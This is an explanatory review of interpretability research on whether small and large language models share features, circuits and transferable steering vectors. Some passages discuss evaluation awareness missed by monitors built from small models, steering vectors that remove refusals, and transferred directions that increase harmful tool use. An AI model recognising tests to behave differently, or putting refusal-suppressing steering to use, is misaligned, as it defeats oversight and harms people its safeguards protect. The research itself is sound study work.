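*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tested a wider range of tasks by training small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups. One such group is the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Given two rearrangements, the network must predict the result of doing one after the other.

They concluded that the networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and choose the rearrangement that best matches the product. A representation of the group assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Each group has several basic representations. For five cards, one assigns 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number, which only narrows the answer down to 60 possibilities.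 Another, which uses four-by-four matrices, is enough to identify the answer.

Fifty networks that differed only in their random seed varied in which representations they learned and how many. Most learned the two just described, but some learned others. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, because the networks shared a method but not the particular features. They also found that transformers learned fewer representations than simpler networks, despite having more parameters, so more parameters don't always mean more features. But the two kinds of network differed in design as well as size.

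If two networks of the same size can learn different features for the same algorithm, a small and a large one presumably can too. The large network might then lack one of the small network's features because it happened to learn another that works equally well. Attributing the difference to size would again require a baseline comparison between networks of the same size.

Other researchers disagreed about what the method was. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem and found an algorithm that sorts rearrangements into sets, such as all those that move the first card to the third position. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts had missed and used it to partly reconcile them. To test their explanation, they turned it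 into a procedure that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. For 45% of the networks trained on five cards, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

Researchers could thus reach different conclusions even about tiny networks that they could examine completely. They know much less about what each component of a language model does, so two descriptions of a circuit may differ even when the circuit is the same. A claim that a circuit is organized differently in a large model than in a small one is more convincing if an explanation of the circuit passes tests on the small model and fails the same tests on the large one.

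### Tasks that small models can't do

The tasks studied in the Pythia models were simple enough for small models to learn, which makes a shared algorithm more likely. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. If only large models can do a task, there is no small-model circuit to compare with theirs.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied such a task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. They looked at how it turns the answer to a multiple-choice question into the right letter. The table shows the accuracy of three Chinchilla models on four-option questions when scored by the letter or by the text of the answer.

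| Parameters | By letter | By text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model knew some of the answers but was no better than chance at choosing the matching letter. It also failed at an artificial version of the task that required no factual knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models lack this skill because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the skill is hard to learn. This fits the finding from the planted-task experiments that larger models can learn from rarer examples.

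Standard methods still worked on the large model. Only 45 of its more than 5,000 components accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the correct letter. Some were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right letter and copy it to the output, much as name-mover heads copy a name. Others were content-gatherer heads, and Merullo's team gave the same name to similar heads in GPT-2 medium. A large model can therefore perform a new task using types of components also found in much smaller models.

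Features were harder to identify. The "correct letter" heads seemed to use a feature for an option's position in the list, such as "third option". This feature explained the heads' behaviour on ordinary questions, but only part of it when random letters replaced A, B, C and D. Finding a familiar type of head in a large model therefore doesn't reveal exactly which features the head uses.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) examined how models manage stored information when they act as agents, and found a similar difference between sizes in the newer Gemma 3 models. The relevant activity was spread over layers 16 to 25 in the 1-billion-parameter model, but concentrated in a hub near the end of the network in the 4-billion-parameter model. The smaller model may have hardly any circuit for this task, rather than one organized differently, because its features for writing and reading memories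 had almost no causal effect. Their scores were 0.06 and 0.05, compared with 0.29 and 0.33 in the larger model.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (November 2026) separates the parts of a circuit that any transformer needs for a task from those that depend on training. It compares how Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM3, a small open model, learn to label new items from examples in the prompt. Qwen and Llama both had heads that read labels from the examples, and both had a default response for when no label applied. But Qwen suppressed labels much more strongly: when every example in the prompt had a different label, Qwen produced a label 10% of the time and Llama 67% of the time. The computation that determines what the label-reading heads attend to relied on two identifiable heads in Qwen, but was spread over many in Llama and SmolLM3.

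These models are similar in size, so the differences must come largely from their design and training. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) likewise found that models of about 1 billion parameters used different circuits for the same multi-step tasks when their architectures differed. This is another reason to compare models of different sizes within one family.

The in-context learning study also tracked the circuit as OLMo 2 models trained. The ability to copy a repeated label appeared first, then the default response, and last the reading heads' ability to tell the classes apart. The 1-billion-parameter model developed the simpler parts of the circuit but never the reading heads, and it never learned the task. Studying only that model would have missed the part of the circuit that makes the task possible.

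## Using findings from small models on larger ones

If inclusion holds, a researcher who finds a feature in a small model can expect to find it in a larger one. The argument has two premises:

1. The small model represents and uses a certain property.
2. The larger model has every feature that the small model has.

Therefore, the larger model represents and uses that property too.

Even if a larger model has all of a small model's features, it may also have others, so a feature's absence from the small model doesn't show whether the larger one has it. A complete catalogue of the small model's features would be a partial list for the larger model, and studying the small model could not show how much was missing. In the quantization model, where the number of quanta is proportional to the number of parameters, a complete catalogue for a 1-billion-parameter model would cover one seventieth of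 what a 70-billion-parameter model learns.

Researchers who conclude that a small model's feature exists in a larger model still have to find its layer and direction there. They also can't assume that changing the feature will have the same effect in both models, which requires functional inclusion. For example, removing the French neuron did far more damage in the smallest Pythia model than in a much larger one.

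### A concept that appears only in larger models

Suppose researchers want to know whether a 70-billion-parameter model can tell a test from real use. They catalogue every feature of a 1-billion-parameter model and find none for "this prompt is a test". They then build a monitor that looks for the catalogued features in the large model.

If only larger models learn to recognize tests, a monitor built from the small model's catalogue of features will miss the feature that matters most. It will miss it even if the large model has every feature in the catalogue. If the researchers had found the feature in the small model, they would at least have known to look for it in the large one.

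Researchers disagree about whether evaluation awareness follows this pattern. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports a signal that grows with model size, although the largest Gemma 3 model did not follow its family's trend. Manek tested 11 models and found the strongest signal in one of the smallest, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with an AUROC of 0.87. The 3-billion-parameter model in the same family reached only 0.69.

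Chinchilla's multiple-choice skill is a clearer case of an ability that appears only in larger models, though it has little to do with safety. Someone who had studied only the smaller Chinchilla models would have had no reason to look for the "correct letter" heads in the largest one.

### The Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis

Femi Bello and colleagues hypothesized that models do more than share features: an affine map connects the activations of any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. In this *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, they imagine one universal space of features, with each model representing part of it.

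Let $\mathbf{c}$ list the strengths of all the universal features on some text, and let the columns of $W$ be their directions in the universal space. The text then has the universal vector $\mathbf{u} = W\mathbf{c}$. Each model compresses this vector with its own matrix, which has as many rows as the model has dimensions:

$$\mathbf{x}_S = P_S\,\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{b}_S, \qquad \mathbf{x}_L = P_L\,\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{b}_L .$$

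To get from the small model to the large one, one first estimates $\mathbf{u}$ from $\mathbf{x}_S$ and then applies $P_L$. The estimate uses the pseudoinverse $P_S^{+}$, the matrix that comes closest to undoing $P_S$. The result is

$$\mathbf{x}_L \approx A\,\mathbf{x}_S + \mathbf{p}, \qquad A = P_L P_S^{+}, \qquad \mathbf{p} = \mathbf{b}_L - A\,\mathbf{b}_S .$$

### What the derivation assumes

Both models' equations contain the same $\mathbf{c}$, so the two models must activate the same features with the same strengths on every text. This is close to what the hypothesis is supposed to explain. It also rules out features that only the large model has. If the large model splits "French" into prose and verse, or recognizes something that the small model doesn't, the strengths differ and the formula for $A$ no longer follows.

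Even when the strengths are identical, the map from the small model to the large one usually can't be exact, because the pseudoinverse can't recover what $P_S$ discarded. Suppose the universal space has three dimensions, for French, code and digits. The small model keeps the first two, and the large model keeps all three. A text with strengths 1, 0 and 2 gives activations of (1, 0) in the small model and (1, 0, 2) in the large one. The map turns (1, 0) into (1, 0, 0), so the strength for digits is lost. The map from large to small is exact, since it only drops the third number.

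Under the framework, a linear map embeds the small model's features in the large model's, provided the large model represents everything the small one does. A steering vector can transfer perfectly from the small model to the large one even if this map misses most of what is in the large model's activations. For example, the small model's "French" direction, (1, 0), maps to (1, 0, 0), which is the large model's "French" direction.

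Bello and colleagues looked for support in the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, each with 16,384 latents. They put each SAE's writing directions in a table, one per row, and fitted a linear map to predict the small model's table from the large model's. The square root of the summed squared errors was about 114, which they considered small. Random tables gave much larger errors.

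The test pairs the first latent in one SAE with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. But separately trained SAEs list their latents in arbitrary order, so these pairs have no reason to match. The error is in fact about what random pairing would produce. If every direction has length 1, as is usual, the small model's table has a total size of $\sqrt{16384} = 128$. With 3,584 coordinates to work with, a linear map can fit about 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the squared total by chance. That leaves an error of

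$$\sqrt{16384 - 3584} \approx 113 .$$

The random tables may have done worse only because their entries were bigger. If the entries had a typical size of 1, the expected error would be about 5,400. Shuffling the rows of one real table and refitting the map would be a fairer comparison.

### Steering Gemma 2 9B with vectors from Gemma 2 2B

The steering experiments are better evidence because they test the map directly. Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens to train affine maps from layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model to layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter one. They meant to match layers at similar relative depths, but *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) notes that the models have 26 and 42 layers. Layer 20 is about 77% of the way through the small model and 48% through the large one, so the maps worked despite a considerable mismatch.

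One steering vector controlled whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. The small model's vector changed the large model's refusals about as much as the large model's own vector did, although each steering strength was tested on only 15 responses.

The team also used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about attitudes and behaviour. For each question, they measured how strongly the large model preferred one answer over the other, both with its own steering vector and with the transferred one. The average correlation between these preferences ranged from 0.73, for questions about short-term rewards, to 0.98, for questions about whether humans are watching.

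These correlations aren't success rates. Even without steering, the model tends to answer "yes" to some questions and "no" to others, so two vectors that did nothing would give a correlation of 1. Correlating the changes from the unsteered answers would avoid this problem. The formula for transferring a vector also adds the map's offset $\mathbf{p}$, which Chen and colleagues rightly left out. As a result, all the transferred vectors share a component unrelated to the behaviour in question.

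In a smaller demonstration, the team made the large model write in capitals, mention dogs or switch to French. A map from the feature strengths in the small model's SAE steered the large model better than a map from the small model's activations. This fits their framework, since an SAE can separate features that overlap in the activations, which a linear map can't always do.

Chen and colleagues' language experiments on the same two models do include success rates, and these varied much more from one vector to another.

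### Transfer through word embeddings

Some methods transfer a steering vector between models without comparing their internal activations. A language model has an output vector for every token, and a token becomes more likely when the final activation points along its vector. Models in one family share a vocabulary, so a researcher can fit a linear map between their token vectors and use it to transfer steering vectors. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) used a similar map to transfer a steering matrix from GPT-2 Large to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters.

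Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, examined why this might work. For each model, they calculated the similarity between every pair among 20,000 tokens. The similarities agreed closely across model sizes in GPT-2 and, for output vectors, in Llama 3. They agreed much less in Gemma 2.

They then steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with vectors from 1- and 3-billion-parameter models. The vectors targeted seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards. In most cases, the large model's answers changed with steering strength in much the same way as they did with its own vectors. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) later used the method to transfer a probe's direction to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model.

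Steering vectors have transferred between Gemma 2 models using maps fitted to activations, even though the models' token vectors have low similarity. Two models therefore don't need closely matching token vectors for one's steering vectors to work on the other.

### Comparisons with the larger model's own vectors

*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer et al., 2025) studied transfer independently. According to Bello and colleagues, the paper mainly used a nonlinear map and got mixed or negative results with affine maps. It also trained the map on the same data it used to compute the steering vectors. This makes transfer easier, but it makes success weaker evidence that the models correspond in general, because the map only has to work for the behaviour in question. Success with a nonlinear map also doesn't establish linear inclusion.

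*VERS* provides one of the few direct comparisons between models of very different sizes. It describes two ways to find a direction that shortens a model's reasoning. One takes the difference between the model's average activation before an ordinary step and its average before a paragraph that begins with "Wait". The other uses the tool that describes activations in words. This method edits the descriptions at 35 points in one solution to predict another step instead of a doubt, then averages the resulting changes in the reconstructed activations. The table shows how much each direction shortened the answers of two larger Qwen3 models on 400 mathematics problems.

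| Direction | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Edited descriptions, from the 1.7B model | 31.9% | 30.2% |
| Average difference, from the larger model itself | 26.7% | 25.9% |
| Average difference, from the 1.7B model | 22.0% | Not tested on these problems |
| Random direction, from the 1.7B model | −6.6% | −7.2% |

The fairest comparison is between the two average-difference directions in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the transferred direction had 82% of the effect of the model's own. The direction from edited descriptions did better than both, but nobody built such a direction in a larger model, so its lead may come from the method rather than the transfer. Shorter reasoning also lowered accuracy on harder competition problems, by between 3 and 6 percentage points in the larger models.

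*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* provides a baseline from transfer between three model families of similar size (8 to 12 billion parameters). Across 12 tests with truthfulness and sentiment, transferred steering vectors kept between 44% and 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. The 82% in *VERS* falls within this range, so transfer between sizes in one family isn't clearly more successful than transfer between families. Probes transferred better, keeping 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. A small model's direction may therefore be more useful for detecting a concept in a larger model than for changing that model's behaviour.

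Results for safety-related behaviour are less consistent. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) transferred directions that affect whether a model uses software tools to carry out harmful requests, testing three pairs of models, the largest model having 70 billion parameters. When they used the directions to make harmful actions more frequent, the transferred direction had more effect than the larger model's own direction in one pair and less in the other two. In one pair, a control direction computed from shuffled labels had more effect than the transferred one, so a large change in behaviour is not enough to show that a direction represents the intended concept.

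### A transfer that fails without a map

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a case in which a trait did not transfer to models of other sizes. In subliminal learning, one model picks up another's trait by training on its outputs, even when those outputs seem unrelated to it. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a preference for cats generated lists of numbers. After training on these numbers, a copy of the original model showed the preference 68% of the time, up from 2%. In Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes trained on the same numbers, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

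The other models may still have features for cats. The experiment didn't convert one model's coordinates into another's. If the numbers carry the trait as a push along a particular direction, as the paper's title suggests, that direction would mean something else in a model with different coordinates.

### Why successful steering isn't evidence of full inclusion

When a transferred vector works, it shows that the large model responds to steering along that direction much as the small model does, but not that the large model uses the direction when it isn't being steered. Lee and colleagues found that the tokens closest to a steering vector often relate to the behaviour it steers. For a preference for immediate rewards, these tokens included "simpler" and "immediate" or, with the vector's sign reversed, "wait". Because each layer adds to the residual stream, some of a vector added at an early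 layer can remain at the final layer and make those words more likely. A transferred vector could work this way even if the large model normally made such choices using quite different features.

To rule this out, a researcher could also check two things in the large model that adding a vector doesn't test: whether its activations move along the direction when the concept comes up in ordinary text, and whether removing the direction weakens the behaviour.

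A handful of successes is also weak evidence about thousands of untested features. If researchers had picked 13 of a small model's features at random and all 13 had transferred, the result would still be consistent, at the usual 5% level, with up to about 21% of its features failing to transfer, since $0.79^{13} \approx 0.05$. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, that would be about 3,400 failures. The behaviours actually tested were not chosen at random. Like the concepts in most probing studies, they were familiar, and probably among the easiest to transfer.

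Finally, transferring directions from a smaller model to a larger one can't reveal what the larger model adds. *VERS* illustrates this with the tool trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The small model and a larger one were given the same text, but they differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. If the tool could detect what was specific to the larger model, its descriptions of the two models should have differed accordingly, but they did so only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30-billion-parameter one. The tool mostly described the text that both models had been given.

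### From the tested sizes to frontier models

Most tests of transfer have used models with at most 8 or 9 billion parameters. The largest receiving model, in *VERS*, has 235 billion, about 140 times as many as the model that supplied the direction. But it is a mixture of experts and uses only about 22 billion for each token. Frontier models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. Bello and colleagues ask at what size linear transfer breaks down, and whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion.

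Researchers also need access to the large model. They have to run it and record its activations to fit a map, and they usually have to tune the steering strength on it too. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model. Even for the developer, working on a small model first saves only part of the work, such as collecting labelled examples or training an SAE. Researchers can still use the small model to decide what to look for, as those who repaired GPT-2 medium did with the GPT-2 small circuit.

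Newer collections of SAEs make it easier to test whether a small model's features also appear in larger models. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents for all five sizes of Gemma 3, at several levels of sparsity. A researcher could match the smallest model's latents against both dictionary sizes in each larger model, though Gemma Scope 2 doesn't include a same-size baseline.

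*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses the suite to examine how latents respond when a text changes language, script or wording, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter model. The main pattern also appeared in the models with 1 and 12 billion parameters. This suggests that a general finding about latents can hold at several sizes, but it doesn't show that the models have the same latents.

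A similar collection, Qwen-Scope, includes SAEs with 65,536 latents for the base version of Qwen3-8B, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Researchers could use these SAEs to check whether any latent corresponds to the direction that *VERS* transferred to Qwen3-8B. Comparing Qwen-Scope's latents with Gemma Scope 2's would be harder, because some differences could come from what each collection leaves out. Qwen-Scope leaves out unusually large activations, while Gemma Scope 2 leaves out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

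### Whether larger models' features stay understandable

Transferring a feature is useful only if people can understand it. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has conjectured that features become easier to understand as models improve, and then harder. Evan Hubinger described this conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and Olah commented on the post that the description was fairly accurate.

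In this account, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled approximations. More powerful models have clearer concepts. For example, Olah said that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is easier to interpret than the older and less accurate AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue up to roughly human-level performance. Beyond that, he thought, models' concepts would be just as clear but increasingly alien. People could still learn some of them, and would find them very useful, but learning them would take more and more effort.

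The conjecture conflicts with strict inclusion, because if better models replace muddled concepts with clear ones, some of a small model's features have no exact counterpart in a large one. Beyond human level, alien concepts might replace familiar ones or only be added to them. If they are only added, a small model's features would still be present in a very capable model, but they might explain less and less of what it does.

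Daniel Filan reviewed the post about a year later and thought the evidence was weak. He argued that image classifiers seem to use concepts close to human ones, but that it is hard to be confident without knowing how a network constructs them. He also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. Humans have many simple concepts that neuroscientists can't read from the wiring of a brain. Hubinger himself suspected that the decline would disappear if people had AI systems to help them interpret the models.

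Larger Llama 2 models have clearer truth directions and larger Pythia models have more specialized neurons, which gives some support to the rising part of the curve. The study of 162 vision models is evidence against it, because the dimensions people found easiest to interpret were no more typical of large models than of small ones.

None of these studies tests the predicted decline. Researchers could look for it by asking people to interpret random samples of latents from models of increasing ability, including some models that outperform human experts. They would need to include latents that nobody can explain.
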